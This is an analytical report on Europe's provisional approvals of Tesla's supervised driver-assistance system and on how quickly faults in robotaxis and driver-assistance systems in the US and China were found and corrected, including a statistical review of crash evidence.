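
Tesla now calls the system Tesla Assisted Driving in Europe. It is driver assistance, despite its old name, "Full Self-Driving (Supervised)". Drivers may take their hands off the wheel, but they must watch the road, and they remain responsible. Sensors track their eyes, and the system warns inattentive drivers and eventually becomes unavailable for a while. Because a human supervises the system, its crash record is weak evidence about driverless taxis.

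### How one country's approval can spread

UN Regulation 171 covers driver assistance systems that steer and control speed. In a detailed account of its review, the Finnish transport agency Traficom (2026) explains that current rules allow a system to steer if the driver's hands stay on the wheel, and allow hands-off driving on motorways. Tesla's system also permits hands-off driving in towns and on country roads. When it cannot reliably determine the speed limit, it can adapt to the speed of other traffic. It also needs some exemptions because a single AI model does the whole task, while the rules are written for separate functions. ETSC's *Questions on RDW's Approval of Tesla FSD Supervised* (2026) adds that the system appears to go beyond what even the next amendments to Regulation 171, which were still in preparation, would allow.

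Article 39 of the EU's vehicle approval law provides a route for technology that does not fit the rules. The manufacturer must show that its product is at least as safe and as clean as the existing requirements would make it. The procedure then has four steps:

1. One country's authority examines the system and grants a provisional approval, valid only in that country.
2. Other countries may recognise the approval or wait.
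3. The Technical Committee – Motor Vehicles, in which every member state has a seat, votes on approval for the whole EU. A proposal needs at least 15 of the 27 states, with at least 65 per cent of the EU's population.
4. If the vote succeeds, the approval is valid everywhere and the Commission must adapt the rules to the technology. Traficom expects this to take about two years, after which every manufacturer could use it. If the vote fails, the national approvals lapse after six months, according to Jakobi, in *Tesla Assisted Driving*.

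Ford also used Article 39 for BlueCruise, its hands-off system for motorways. Article 39 lets each government decide for itself, so countries can be compared. An ordinary EU approval is valid in every member state from the start, so the timing doesn't differ between countries.

### The dates of recognition

The Dutch vehicle authority, RDW, granted the provisional approval on 10 April. Lithuania had accepted it by 20 May, when Electrek (2026) reported the decision, and Estonia by 29 May, according to Tesla North's *Tesla FSD Supervised Approved in Estonia as Europe Rollout Gains Pace* (2026). The dates for Denmark and Belgium come from Tesla North's *Tesla FSD Supervised is Now Rolling Out in Belgium* (2026). On 12 June the European Transport Safety Council wrote to nearly every transport ministry that had not yet accepted the approval. Its *Tesla "FSD (Supervised)"* (2026) lists only the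 Netherlands, Lithuania, Estonia, Denmark and Belgium as exceptions.

Ten countries had approved the system by early November, most recently Latvia, according to *荷兰RDW批准特斯拉欧洲FSD调整* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网. Finland was the eleventh, according to *Finland approves Tesla driver assistance system* (Vimal, 2026). The Italian transport ministry issued a provisional approval, the twelfth, on 20 November, according to *在欧洲已拿下12国，特斯拉辅助驾驶系统获意大利运行许可* (2026), from another Chinese site, 新浪网.

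| Country | Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|---|
| Netherlands | 10 April | Provisional approval |
| Lithuania | By 20 May | Recognition |
| Estonia | By 29 May | Recognition |
| Denmark | 9 June | Recognition |
| Belgium | 10 June | Flemish minister's approval; Tesla began the rollout the next day |
| Croatia and three other countries | Between mid-June and October | Recognition |
| Latvia | October | Recognition |
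| Finland | By 12 November | Recognition |
| Italy | 20 November | Provisional approval |

The EU-wide vote has slipped repeatedly. In June, Traficom expected it in October. The committee's December meeting then moved from the 1st to the 7th and finally to the 15th, with no reason given, according to Faisal (2026), in *EU May Finally Vote on Tesla's Assisted-Driving System on December 15*. The Commission has confirmed the meeting date, as The Star's *EU postpones discussion to approve Tesla's self-driving tech* (2026) reported, but not that a vote will take place. The draft agenda allows for one, and on 1 December ETSC's *Q&A* (2026) still described a vote only as possible.

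If the committee votes, the number of countries in favour could be close to the 15 required. France, which had refused the system in July, announced on 4 December that it would vote in favour, according to Claims Journal's *France to Support Authorization of Tesla's Assisted Driving Technology at EU Level* (2026). Germany's transport minister, Steffen Bilger, also wants prompt approval, according to BMV's *Aktueller Stand bei der Genehmigung eines Tesla-Assistenzsystems*. If both countries vote with all twelve that already allow the system, the total is 14, one short. The population requirement is less of an obstacle, because Germany, France and Italy alone have nearly half of the EU's people.

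### What the Dutch authority examined

RDW worked on the application for more than 18 months. Its *Explanation of the type approval of FSD Supervised*, published in June, describes over 1,000 test runs and more than 3,000 hours of testing on tracks and public roads, including in busy city traffic and extreme weather. RDW also used data from 1.8 million kilometres of European driving with the system. It compared data from test vehicles with the system to data from the newest Tesla models without it, and its own specialists checked how Tesla had collected and analysed the data.

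Comparing Teslas with other Teslas is sensible. Whatever software it ran, a new Tesla would probably look safer than the average European car, which is older and has fewer crash-avoidance features. But the drivers may have differed. In Finland, the test permits let Tesla's own drivers use the system. If company drivers also covered most of the 1.8 million kilometres elsewhere, the comparison was between people who supervise software for a living and ordinary owners, and part of any advantage could be due to the drivers. RDW's account does not explain how it dealt with this.

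The distance was also far too short to measure a death rate. Dutch roads have roughly five deaths per billion vehicle-kilometres, so average traffic would cause about 0.01 deaths over 1.8 million kilometres. RDW's conclusion must therefore depend on milder events, its own tests, and the assumptions needed to interpret them.

European law requires Tesla to report once a year after approval, but RDW has raised this to once a month for the time being. RDW can investigate further or impose measures on the manufacturer if the data look bad. The Dutch approval therefore combines a long check before use with unusually frequent reports afterwards, and either could help explain a good safety record.

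RDW has also weakened its safety claim. In April, it wrote that strict monitoring of the driver made the system "safer than other driver assistance systems". In June, it gave the same reason for calling the system "at least as safe", which matches the legal test in Article 39 because that test requires only equivalence. RDW did not explain the change, which could be a correction or just more careful drafting. Both versions compare the system with other assistance systems, so neither establishes that a driver is safer using Tesla's system than driving without it.

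### What 24 million kilometres can rule out

By mid-June, nearly 40,000 Dutch Teslas with the system had driven about 24 million kilometres since the approval "without any relevant incidents", according to RDW. That is about nine kilometres per car per day over 67 days. Such a low average suggests that RDW counted only the distance driven with the system on, or that many cars received the software late. If the total includes kilometres driven by a human alone, those kilometres are no evidence about the system.

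Suppose the system was on throughout and nobody died. The highest death rate consistent with the record would then be, by the rule of three, three in 24 million kilometres, or 125 per billion, which is about 25 times the Dutch average.

| If the system's death rate were | Expected deaths in 24 million km | Chance of no deaths |
|---|---|---|
| The Dutch average | 0.12 | 89% |
| Three times the average | 0.36 | 70% |
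| Ten times the average | 1.2 | 30% |
| 25 times the average | 3 | 5% |

Dutch Teslas would have to drive about 600 million kilometres without a death to show that the system is no deadlier than average traffic. At the pace of those first weeks, that would take more than four and a half years. The national average is also a lenient benchmark because it includes cyclists who die in falls with no car nearby, so a fairer comparison would probably be less favourable to the system.

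The record could be much more informative about injuries, depending on what "relevant" means. At the American rate of reported injuries in 2013, 24 million kilometres of driving would produce 11 or 12. A record of none would put the system's rate at no more than about a quarter of the American one, which would be impressive even allowing for new cars and Dutch roads. But RDW's statement does not define a relevant incident. If it means a crash that the software caused, a crash in which the driver failed to correct the software's mistake in time might not count. RDW could make the record usable as evidence by publishing its definition, along with counts of injuries and airbag deployments.

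RDW repeated the reassurance in late November. Its approvals manager, Bernd van Nieuwenhoven, said it had not needed to intervene over any relevant incident since April, according to TecStudio's *RDW não precisou intervir em incidentes relevantes com direção assistida da Tesla* (2026). TecStudio notes that this does not mean no incidents occurred. The statement included no new distance figure, so nobody can calculate a better limit from it.

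Another problem is that the June figures cover at most the first ten weeks of anyone's use. Traficom says the system manages risk mainly through the driver's monitoring and intervention. New users probably watch closely, and overconfidence may develop only over months, as ETSC suggested when it questioned RDW.

### The dispute over the evidence

ETSC's main complaint is that nobody outside the process can check RDW's reasoning. Its *Letter to Minister on FSD Supervised* argues that the system contributes to road safety only if it prevents crashes and introduces no new risks. ETSC found no public evidence on either point. According to ETSC, independent research has found no benefit from this kind of assistance beyond that of the crash-avoidance technology EU law already requires in new cars. If so, equivalence with other assistance systems is a low standard, because those systems may not make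 driving safer either.

RDW replied that it can't publish everything because applications contain commercially sensitive information. That is a fair reason to withhold source code or sensor designs, but a much weaker one for withholding each group's number of crashes and distance driven, which would reveal little about how the software works.

Reuters also questioned the reliability of Tesla's own numbers. On 28 May it published an investigation of the company's safety claims, based partly on interviews with nine data labellers and a former self-driving engineer, according to ETSC's *Lithuania and Estonia authorise Tesla FSD with Belgium and Greece fast-tracking*. In mid-June it reported that Tesla had overstated safety data in its Dutch application. RDW denied that Tesla had misled it and stressed that it had also done its own tests, according to NL Times' *Dutch regulator rejects claims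 Tesla misled regulators on self-driving safety data* (2026).

RDW's account of its method answers part of this criticism. RDW says it compared European cars with other European cars, so a flaw in Tesla's American statistics would not automatically affect the result. It had also explained in April that European and American cars run different software versions and cannot be compared one-to-one. This weakens ETSC's argument from American federal investigations of the system, but it also means Tesla cannot use its much larger American mileage as evidence for the European version. The case for approval then depends on 1.8 million European kilometres and RDW's tests, which makes the unpublished comparison more important.

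### The speed margin

The clearest change since approval concerns speeding. When approved in April, the system let drivers set a margin of up to 50 per cent above the speed limit it detected. On a 50 km/h street, that allowed 75 km/h, which makes the braking distance 2.25 times as long. The system did not always drive at the maximum, because it still adapted to the situation, and it could not exceed 120 km/h on Finnish motorways.

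Tesla defended the margin by arguing that drivers need some freedom when the system misreads a limit and goes too slowly, and that a car that keeps strictly to the limit can disrupt traffic when everyone else is speeding. Traficom accepted that the margin gave flexibility but noted that it also enabled deliberate speeding, which is already very common in Finland. It also worried that a system based on deep learning might struggle at unusual speeds it hadn't been trained for. In September, ETSC's *Tesla FSD speed offset function breaches UN and EU rules* (2026) called on governments to reject two of the speed functions.

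On 3 November RDW approved Tesla's request to cut the speed margin from 50 to 10 per cent (Afonso, 2026, *Tesla FSD Speed Margin Cut to 10% From 50%*). The setting now returns to zero each time the car starts. According to Jakobi, other restrictions followed the same concerns, and drivers must now hold the wheel when driving above 130 km/h and receive attention warnings earlier.

These changes were a response to Germany and France, whose votes Tesla needed, rather than to any published crash data. Germany had said it would support EU approval if Tesla renamed the system and limited the margin to 10 per cent, and France had objected to the speeds and the driver monitoring. This is good evidence that a pending approval gives regulators leverage, and that a second set of reviewers can object to something the first accepted. It also reflects slightly badly on the Dutch check, which had passed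 a car that could be set to drive at 75 in a 50 zone.

RDW concluded that the new settings would not harm the system's performance and that the existing approval still applied, so it did not amend the document. This update made the rules for drivers stricter, and few people would want to delay it. But the decision shows how much a system's behaviour can change under one approval. More changes may come. The Netherlands submitted a revised list to the Commission on 10 November, and Jakobi reports that everyone involved considers technical changes necessary before EU-wide approval.

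### Who tested the system besides the Dutch

Lithuania did no tests of its own, according to Electrek. Estonia also relied on the Dutch approval. Its officials pointed out that autonomous and remote-controlled vehicles had used the country's roads since 2017, but those were different vehicles, so that experience did not test Tesla's system.

Belgium is the best-documented exception. Flanders authorised trials on public roads with at least one vehicle, and the minister signed the approval after Tesla completed them. The trials provided local experience, but Tesla did the driving, and testing one or a few cars over several weeks could reveal only frequent faults.

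Finland examined the Dutch documents most closely. Traficom reviewed them with RDW and Tesla, which had held Finnish test permits for several years. The agency asked what happens on slippery roads, and how well cameras can judge overtaking where bends and hills block the view. It also identified a problem with hands-off driving. In an emergency, drivers must first find the wheel, which may be turning under the system's control, while watching the road. The unusually shaped wheel in some Teslas makes this harder. Finland recognised the approval only in November, after the speed margin had come down.

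France promised in September to do its own tests, but it is not among the twelve. The available accounts describe no national test in Denmark, Croatia, Latvia or Italy. The twelve approvals therefore rest mainly on one technical assessment, with some local driving in Belgium and a serious document review in Finland, and they can't be treated as twelve independent judgements that the system is safe. If RDW overlooked a fault, most of the other countries had little chance of finding it.

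### A crash study from the different dates

Because the countries relied on a shared assessment, their approvals are poor evidence that the Dutch were right, but the rollout is easier to study. Few countries did any testing, so differences in how carefully they tested barely affect the comparison.

A study could follow every Tesla new enough to run the system, both in countries that had recognised the approval and in those that had not. It should include owners who never switch the system on, because those who use it may be more cautious than other drivers or may use it only on easy roads. Researchers who compared users with non-users would mistake those differences for an effect of the software.

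Older Teslas offer a second comparison. The approval applies only to the latest hardware, of which Finland has about 6,500 cars, and Tesla has not started the procedure for earlier versions. A hard winter or a police campaign against speeding should affect old and new Teslas in the same country in similar ways. The estimate would be

effect = (N − O) in approving countries − (N − O) in other countries

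where N is the change in crashes per million kilometres among newer Teslas after the system arrives, and O is the change among older ones. This is a difference-in-differences with one more difference. It assumes that, without the system, the gap between newer and older cars would have changed by the same amount in both groups of countries.

This example uses invented numbers to illustrate how much data the study would need. Suppose the 40,000 Dutch cars each drive 15,000 kilometres a year and have 0.3 injury crashes per million kilometres, or 180 a year in total. If the system is on for a quarter of the distance and prevents a fifth of crashes while it is on, it would prevent 5 per cent of the total, or nine crashes a year. A count that averages 180 often varies by 13 or more from year to year by chance, so the effect would be indistinguishable from chance variation even before allowing for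 uncertainty in the comparison groups.

Insurance claims for minor damage are much more common. If there were 3,600 a year, the same 5 per cent would be 180 claims. That one count would vary by about 60 by chance, but the estimate combines eight counts (newer and older cars, before and after, in both groups of countries). If all eight were of similar size, the estimate's chance variation would be about 170, nearly as large as the effect. A reliable result would need about seven times as much data. Finland's 6,500 cars could not provide that alone, but pooling the twelve countries and following them for longer might.

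The date of recognition is not always the right starting point either, because drivers may receive the software later. Belgian drivers began to receive it a day after the minister's approval, and the gap could be longer elsewhere. If the EU-wide vote succeeds, Tesla will choose when to activate the system in France and on which cars, according to *La France votera pour la conduite assistée de Tesla dans l'UE* (Loupia, 2026). Researchers would need the activation date for each car. Tesla has these dates, and governments could require it to supply them.

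The first ten countries recognised the system with the 50 per cent margin before the November update, though Latvia did so at most about a month before. Finland and Italy recognised it only after RDW had approved the lower limit. A study that treated the system as the same in all twelve countries would therefore mix two versions. Separating the versions could show whether the wider margin caused harm, although the early period is short.

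A successful vote in December would soon remove most of the comparison group, with the last countries joining about eight months after the Netherlands. A failed vote might be more useful to researchers, because the national approvals would lapse six months later and the system would be switched off in twelve countries at about the same time. Any effect on crashes should then reverse. To learn from either outcome, governments would have to start collecting comparable data on claims, distances driven and activation dates now.

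Such a study would estimate how the system affects crash rates, which would test RDW's prediction of equal safety. It could not estimate how much the Dutch review improved safety, because no EU country allowed the system without that review.

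## Whether faults are found and corrected soon enough after release

In the best-documented cases since 2018, robotaxi companies usually produced a fix for a fault within weeks. Noticing the fault took anywhere from hours to years, and in three cases the same dangerous behaviour came back after a recall.

Most of these cases are American because the United States publishes recall reports and investigation files. They include only failures that became public, so they cannot show what share of all faults is caught.

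### Uber's test car in Arizona

On 18 March 2018, an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. An automated system was driving, and an employee in the driver's seat was supposed to step in if it made a mistake. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates serious crashes, reconstructed the last seconds before the crash in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

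The radar detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact, when the car was travelling at 44 mph. The software kept reclassifying her as a vehicle, a bicycle or an unknown object. Each time, it discarded her earlier positions, so it could not determine that she was crossing. It also made no allowance for people crossing away from a crosswalk. It detected an emergency 1.2 seconds before impact, then delayed braking for a second, as designed, in case of a false alarm. Uber had also disabled the emergency braking that Volvo had built into the car. The employee had spent about a third of the time the car was moving looking down towards where she had put her phone.

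Within the system's braking limits, the car could have stopped in about 41 metres, a distance it covered in just over two seconds at that speed. A correct prediction at any point in the first three seconds after detection would have left enough distance to stop.

Arizona's authorities had collected no safety information from companies testing there, according to IEEE Spectrum's *NTSB Investigation Into Deadly Uber Self-Driving Car Crash Reveals Lax Attitude Toward Safety*. The NTSB found that Uber's cars had been in 37 crashes and incidents in automated mode before the deadly crash. These would have been a weak warning, because in 33 of them another vehicle hit Uber's car, and two were vandalism.

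Uber stopped testing the next day, and Arizona's governor suspended its permission to test on 26 March. Uber announced the end of its Arizona tests in May, a day before the NTSB published its preliminary report, according to *NTSB Sheds New Light on Self-Driving Uber's Fatal Pedestrian Collision*. The final report came 20 months after the crash. By then Uber had changed its software to keep an object's history when reclassifying it, and had turned Volvo's emergency braking back on.

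This case is the best argument for checking vehicles before they go on public roads. A track test with a dummy crossing away from a crosswalk would probably have exposed the flaw in an afternoon. According to CollisionWeek's *NTSB Says 'Inadequate Safety Culture' Contributed to Uber Automated Test Vehicle Crash* (2019), the NTSB named Arizona's insufficient oversight as a contributing factor and called for a federal review before test vehicles use public roads. NHTSA still has no such general review. However, Uber was also testing in San Francisco, and California already required a permit, so a permit without a suitable test would not have been enough.

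### Cruise in San Francisco

On 2 October 2023 a human driver hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and knocked her into the path of a Cruise robotaxi. The robotaxi braked hard but ran over her before stopping. It then tried to pull over with her still underneath, travelling about 20 feet at up to 7 mph, according to a document published by the CPUC, the state commission that authorises paid rides.

California's DMV met Cruise the next day. The video officials saw ended at the first stop, and Cruise did not tell them the car had moved again, according to the DMV letter quoted in PowerNation's *California Suspends Cruise Robotaxis Claiming GM "Misrepresented" The Autonomous Cars' Safety*. The DMV learned of the second movement from another government agency and received the rest of the footage on 13 October. IoT World Today's *Cruise Self-Driving Taxi Operations Suspended in California* reported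 that Cruise maintained it had shared the full video.

On 24 October, 22 days after the crash, the DMV suspended Cruise's permits for driverless testing and deployment. California DMV's *DMV Statement on Cruise LLC Suspension* (2023) set no end date. Cruise then grounded its driverless fleet nationwide, as Fortune (2023) reported, and in November it recalled 950 vehicles to change how they behave after a collision. The fines came about a year after the crash. Cruise agreed to pay NHTSA $1.5 million in September 2024 for incomplete crash reports, and a $500,000 criminal fine that November for a false report. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024.

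Cruise had already been through California's approval process. In August 2023 the CPUC had voted to let it charge for driverless rides throughout San Francisco at all hours. Soon afterwards, the DMV had asked it to halve its fleet after two other incidents, including a collision with a fire engine. This reduced the number of miles driven, but every remaining car still had the same software.

An approval test probably wouldn't include this exact chain of events, but an examiner could have asked more broadly what the car does after it hits someone, and whether it stays still until a person has checked. The permit let the state act quickly, because the DMV could stop the service once it found an unreasonable risk, without first proving a defect in court. However, the DMV based its first assessment on a video the company had chosen to show.

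### Waymo and stopped school buses

American drivers must stop for a school bus that is loading or unloading children with its red lights flashing and its stop arm out. In August 2025 Waymo released software with a new method of predicting what other road users will do. As a side effect, the software sometimes calculated that a Waymo car waiting for a school bus was blocking the bus, and the car drove on. Most of the early dates come from Waymo's account in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025).

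| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| Mid-September 2025 | Most of the fleet has the new software |
| 22 September | First violation that Waymo later linked to the fault |
| 17 October | NHTSA opens an investigation |
| 30 October | Waymo decides to send out an urgent fix |
| 5–17 November | All 3,067 affected vehicles receive the fix |
| 10 December | Waymo files the recall |
| 12 January 2026 | A Waymo car passes another stopped bus in Austin |
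| 6 November 2026 | NHTSA opens an inquiry into whether the fix was adequate |

Waymo's monitoring detected the September event, and its engineers found the cause in October while investigating a rise in violations. NHTSA learned of the problem from the press. Michigan Public (2025) reported that the Atlanta station WXIA-TV had broadcast video of a Waymo car driving around a school bus, and NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025) lists one media report as the only incident on file. The agency reasoned that a fleet driving two million miles a week had probably done this before. NHTSA could not have learned of the problem through the federal crash-reporting order, because the cars had not hit anything.

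In Austin, cameras on the buses recorded the violations and the school district reported them to police, according to Education Week (2026). In one case, a student was still in the road (School Bus Fleet). The district counted 19 violations and complained that five came after Waymo wrote in a letter on 5 November that updates were in place, according to Transport Topics' *3,000 Waymo Taxis Recalled After School Bus Passing Problems*. Some of those five may have involved cars that had not yet received the fix, since the rollout only began that day.

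The district asked Waymo to stop running its cars while children were travelling to and from school. Waymo refused, saying it believed its updated cars handled school buses better than human drivers do, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025). By mid-January the district had counted 24 illegal passes, as School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses* reported.

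The January violation had a different immediate cause. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) describes how the Waymo car stopped correctly and sent a remote assistant a query about whether the bus had active signals. The assistant wrongly answered "No", and the car drove past the bus, as did five other vehicles. The software fix may therefore have worked as intended while children still faced the same danger.

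In November 2026 NHTSA said that most of the incidents it had identified came after the fix, according to Reuters' *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026). That could be true even if the fix greatly reduced incidents, because the faulty software was in wide use for only about nine weeks before the fix was complete, while the following year contained roughly 35 school weeks. If NHTSA collected reports throughout and the weekly number of incidents had not changed, about 80 per cent would have come after the fix. If only slightly more than half did, the weekly number fell by about three-quarters.

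The public cannot tell which is closer to the truth because the total is hidden, as Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026) points out. St-Pierre's *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions* (2026) reports that Waymo says it has received no school-bus citations since March 2026. That is encouraging, but a car is cited only when a camera or an officer catches it.

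Approval before launch could not have caught the original fault, because an update introduced it years after Waymo began driverless service. A requirement to repeat a standard school-bus test after each major update might have caught it. The test would need many runs, since the fault appeared only in certain circumstances.

### Waymo and closed freeway lanes

In April 2026 six Waymo cars in Phoenix drove past ramp-closure signs into freeway roadworks, one on the 11th and five on the 19th. Waymo restricted freeway driving while it improved how its cars responded to closures. On 18 May seven more cars entered closed lanes in the San Francisco Bay Area, driving between the cones. Waymo imposed restrictions again the next day and decided on a recall in June. All 3,871 affected vehicles had new software by 29 June, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026).

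It did not solve the problem. Eight more closed-lane incidents occurred between 1 October and 6 November, and three more on 9 November, according to *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026). California barred Waymo from its freeways on 11 November. Waymo later recalled all 4,488 of its vehicles, and for now the remedy is to keep them off freeways. Waymo had handled flooded roads similarly that spring. By 20 April all affected cars had tighter weather restrictions and updated maps, but a permanent remedy was still in development, according to a recall letter from NHTSA.

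Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* reports that Waymo described the November episodes as "largely isolated incidents". None of the 11 closed-lane incidents caused a collision or injury. Outsiders cannot calculate how often the cars made this mistake because they don't know how many freeway miles the cars drove. But road workers may have little more than a row of cones between them and traffic, so waiting for an injury would be a poor way to decide whether to act.

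Roadworks are an obvious subject for an approval test, and an official test might well have found the fault. But Waymo judged its June software good enough to return to freeways, and the problem was back within months. An official test with a few standard layouts of cones might also have passed that version. The state has responded to this failure after release by adding a check before use. Potter reports that before its cars return, Waymo must now show the DMV that they can reliably detect and respond to construction zones and emergency vehicles.

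### Tesla's Autopilot and its successors

Correcting Tesla's Autopilot, a driver-assistance system, took much longer. In May 2016 a driver in Florida died when neither he nor Autopilot braked for a lorry crossing the road. NHTSA closed its investigation in January 2017 without finding a defect. That September, the NTSB, which cannot order changes, recommended that carmakers prevent drivers from using such systems on roads they were not designed for.

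In January 2018 a Tesla on Autopilot hit a parked fire engine in Culver City, California. NHTSA had identified 11 crashes at emergency scenes when it opened a new investigation in August 2021. Tesla did not agree with NHTSA's analysis, but in December 2023 it recalled about two million cars and sent them software with stronger warnings for inattentive drivers. When NHTSA closed the investigation in April 2024, it had found at least 13 fatal crashes in which foreseeable driver misuse appeared to play a part.

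NHTSA immediately opened a new inquiry into whether the recall had worked, citing 20 crashes involving cars that had received the update. Twenty crashes among two million cars do not by themselves show that the update failed, since nobody expected it to prevent every crash. The stronger criticism was that drivers had to opt in to part of the remedy and could easily reverse it, a weakness an examiner could have seen without any crash data.

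The agency has since turned to Tesla's "Full Self-Driving (Supervised)". It opened an investigation in October 2024 after four crashes in poor visibility, one of which killed a pedestrian, and another in October 2025 after reports of cars running red lights and entering the wrong lane. It also questioned Tesla about its robotaxis in June 2025, days after they began carrying passengers in Austin with an employee on board, because videos showed them driving erratically. In August 2025 it began examining why Tesla had submitted some crash reports months late. Late reports delay the response of a regulator that relies on them to learn of crashes.

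A review before sale could probably have forced an earlier decision on Autopilot's driver monitoring, because the NTSB had described the problem six years before the recall. It is less clear that officials would have decided well, since NHTSA investigated the first death and found no defect, and the same officials might have approved the system.

### Driver assistance and robotaxis in China

On 29 March 2025, a Xiaomi SU7 car hit a barrier at roadworks on an expressway in Anhui province, killing three students. Xiaomi said the car had been travelling at 116 km/h with driver assistance on, and that the system had warned the driver a few seconds before impact.

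At a meeting with carmakers on 16 April, the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology told them not to exaggerate what driver assistance can do, present it as autonomous driving, or use customers to test unfinished software. It also demanded tighter control of software updates. The ministry and the market regulator had already issued stricter rules on updates in February, so the crash may have sped up a change that was under way. In September, Xiaomi recalled about 117,000 cars to improve the assistance software.

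Approval before sale can catch only the faults that examiners look for. The SU7 needed government approval before sale, but China had no mandatory national standard for this kind of driver assistance. The ministry did not publish a draft standard until September 2025.

Chinese robotaxis have also had public failures. In August 2025 a Baidu car carrying a passenger fell into a construction pit in Chongqing, and in December a robotaxi run by the company Hello hit two pedestrians in Zhuzhou. On 31 March 2026 around a hundred Baidu robotaxis stopped in traffic in Wuhan, leaving some passengers stuck. Police blamed a system failure. Testing one car at a time would probably not reveal a fault that stops a whole fleet at once.

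Chinese authorities do not publish reports of individual robotaxi crashes, the distance each fleet drives, or dated accounts of how a company found and fixed a fault. Outsiders cannot tell whether there were warnings before the Wuhan stoppage or whether the correction worked. A short list of known Chinese incidents is therefore not evidence that the cars rarely fail.

### How long correction took

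The table counts from the first known event in each case. Earlier incidents that nobody noticed would make the true delays longer.

| Case and first known event | Time to official action | Time to correction | Recurrence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uber, 18 March 2018 | 8 days (state suspended tests) | 1 day (Uber stopped testing) | None in Arizona, where tests ended |
| Cruise, 2 October 2023 | 22 days (state suspended permits) | About 5 weeks (recall) | Driverless service never resumed |
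| Waymo, school buses, 22 September 2025 | 25 days (federal investigation) | 56 days (all cars updated) | Yes, within 56 days of the fix |
| Waymo, closed lanes, 11 April 2026 | 214 days (state freeway ban) | 79 days (all cars updated) | Yes, three to four months after the fix |
| Tesla Autopilot, emergency scenes, January 2018 | 3.6 years (federal investigation) | 5.9 years (recall) | Yes, NHTSA cited further crashes within five months |
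| Xiaomi SU7, 29 March 2025 | 18 days (ministry met carmakers) | About 6 months (recall) | Not known |

Waymo's cars were driving two million miles a week, so they covered about 16 million miles between the first known school-bus violation and the day Waymo finished rolling out the fix. The rollout took only 12 days for more than 3,000 cars because Waymo owns them all. But the company designs the fix, and NHTSA does not have to approve it before the cars go back into service, so if the company has misunderstood the problem, a recall will quickly install an inadequate fix across the recalled cars.

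Suspending a permit stops the danger even when nobody knows the cause, but it also ends safe rides. A narrower restriction avoids much of that loss if it matches the fault. Barring Waymo from freeways kept its cars away from the places where they had been entering closed lanes, whereas halving Cruise's fleet had only reduced how often a fault in its cars could recur. A state must know about a problem before it can suspend or restrict a permit.

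Fines come too late to protect anyone from the fault itself. NHTSA fined Cruise a year after the crash, and the amount was small for a company on which General Motors had spent billions. Losing its permits probably hurt Cruise far more. Punishing incomplete reporting, as this fine did, is still worthwhile because every other regulatory tool depends on honest reports.

### Who noticed, and whether approval would have helped

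Regulators were rarely the first to notice faults. The Uber and Xiaomi faults came to light through deaths. A television station and a school district exposed the school-bus violations, another agency told the DMV that a Cruise car had moved a second time, and a widely shared video showed a Waymo car trying to pass a highway patrol roadblock in November 2026. Waymo's own monitoring often worked, and the company restricted freeway driving in April and May before California imposed its ban. This is to Waymo's credit, but it also means the public was relying on the company to act on what it knew.

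Supporters of releasing first and fixing faults later can reply that Waymo's school-bus and closed-lane faults led to no reported injuries, and that real traffic revealed problems that tests had missed. An approval system that held back every update would also have held back the November 2025 school-bus fix. Supporters can add that a Cruise car dragged a pedestrian along the road even though the company had its approvals.

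Supporters of prior approval can answer that luck played a part. A car that passes a school bus while a student is in the road endangers the student even if it hits no one. Simple tests would probably have caught Uber's failure to handle a pedestrian away from a crosswalk, and a review of Autopilot's driver monitoring might have prevented deaths in the years before the recall.

These cases make the argument for an independent check at least as strong after a failure as before the first launch. Three recalls were followed by more of the same behaviour, and in each case the company had designed and tested its own remedy. Before a company resumes the kind of driving that went wrong, a regulator could require it to pass tests based on the known incidents. These tests would be much easier to write than a general driving exam, because the regulator would already know what to look for. They would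 still miss new causes, such as the remote assistant's wrong answer in Austin, so regulators would also need reports of dangerous violations that do not end in a crash.

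## Whether crash rates differ because the rules differ

Comparing one company's crash rates under strict and lenient rules might show whether strict rules make automated vehicles safer overall, which accounts of individual faults cannot. Waymo is the only robotaxi company that publishes enough mileage for this comparison, and its crash rates do not vary consistently with the strictness of the rules. Strict rules could still make its cars safer without producing such a pattern, because Waymo can use an improvement it makes for one state in all the others.

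### Waymo's record against human drivers

By the end of June 2026, Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in five American metropolitan areas. Its safety page compares its crashes on ordinary streets, regardless of fault, with the number human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same places. The counts in the table are calculated from the percentages and differences Waymo publishes.

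| Outcome | Waymo crashes | Expected with human drivers | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 183 | 1,024 | −82% |
| Airbag deployment in any vehicle | 80 | 437 | −82% |
| Serious injury or death | 3 | 58 | −95% |

Waymo's counts come from its federal crash reports, and the human rates come from police records and traffic data for the same counties. Waymo raises the human injury rate to allow for the estimated 32 per cent of injury crashes that nobody reports to the police. It also weights the human rates towards the parts of each city where its cars drive most, because a mile in a dense centre is usually riskier than a mile in a suburb.

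The overall result does not depend on the correction for unreported crashes. Without it, the injury crash rate for human drivers would fall from 3.77 to about 2.56 per million miles, and Waymo's rate of 0.67 would still be 74 per cent lower. The adjustment for location matters much more when comparing cities.

The comparison counts vehicles in crashes, rather than crashes, for both Waymo and human drivers. When two human drivers collide, the human total rises by two, because the human mileage includes the miles of both cars. An average crash involves 1.8 vehicles, so comparing Waymo's rate with human crashes per mile will make human drivers look almost twice as safe as they are.

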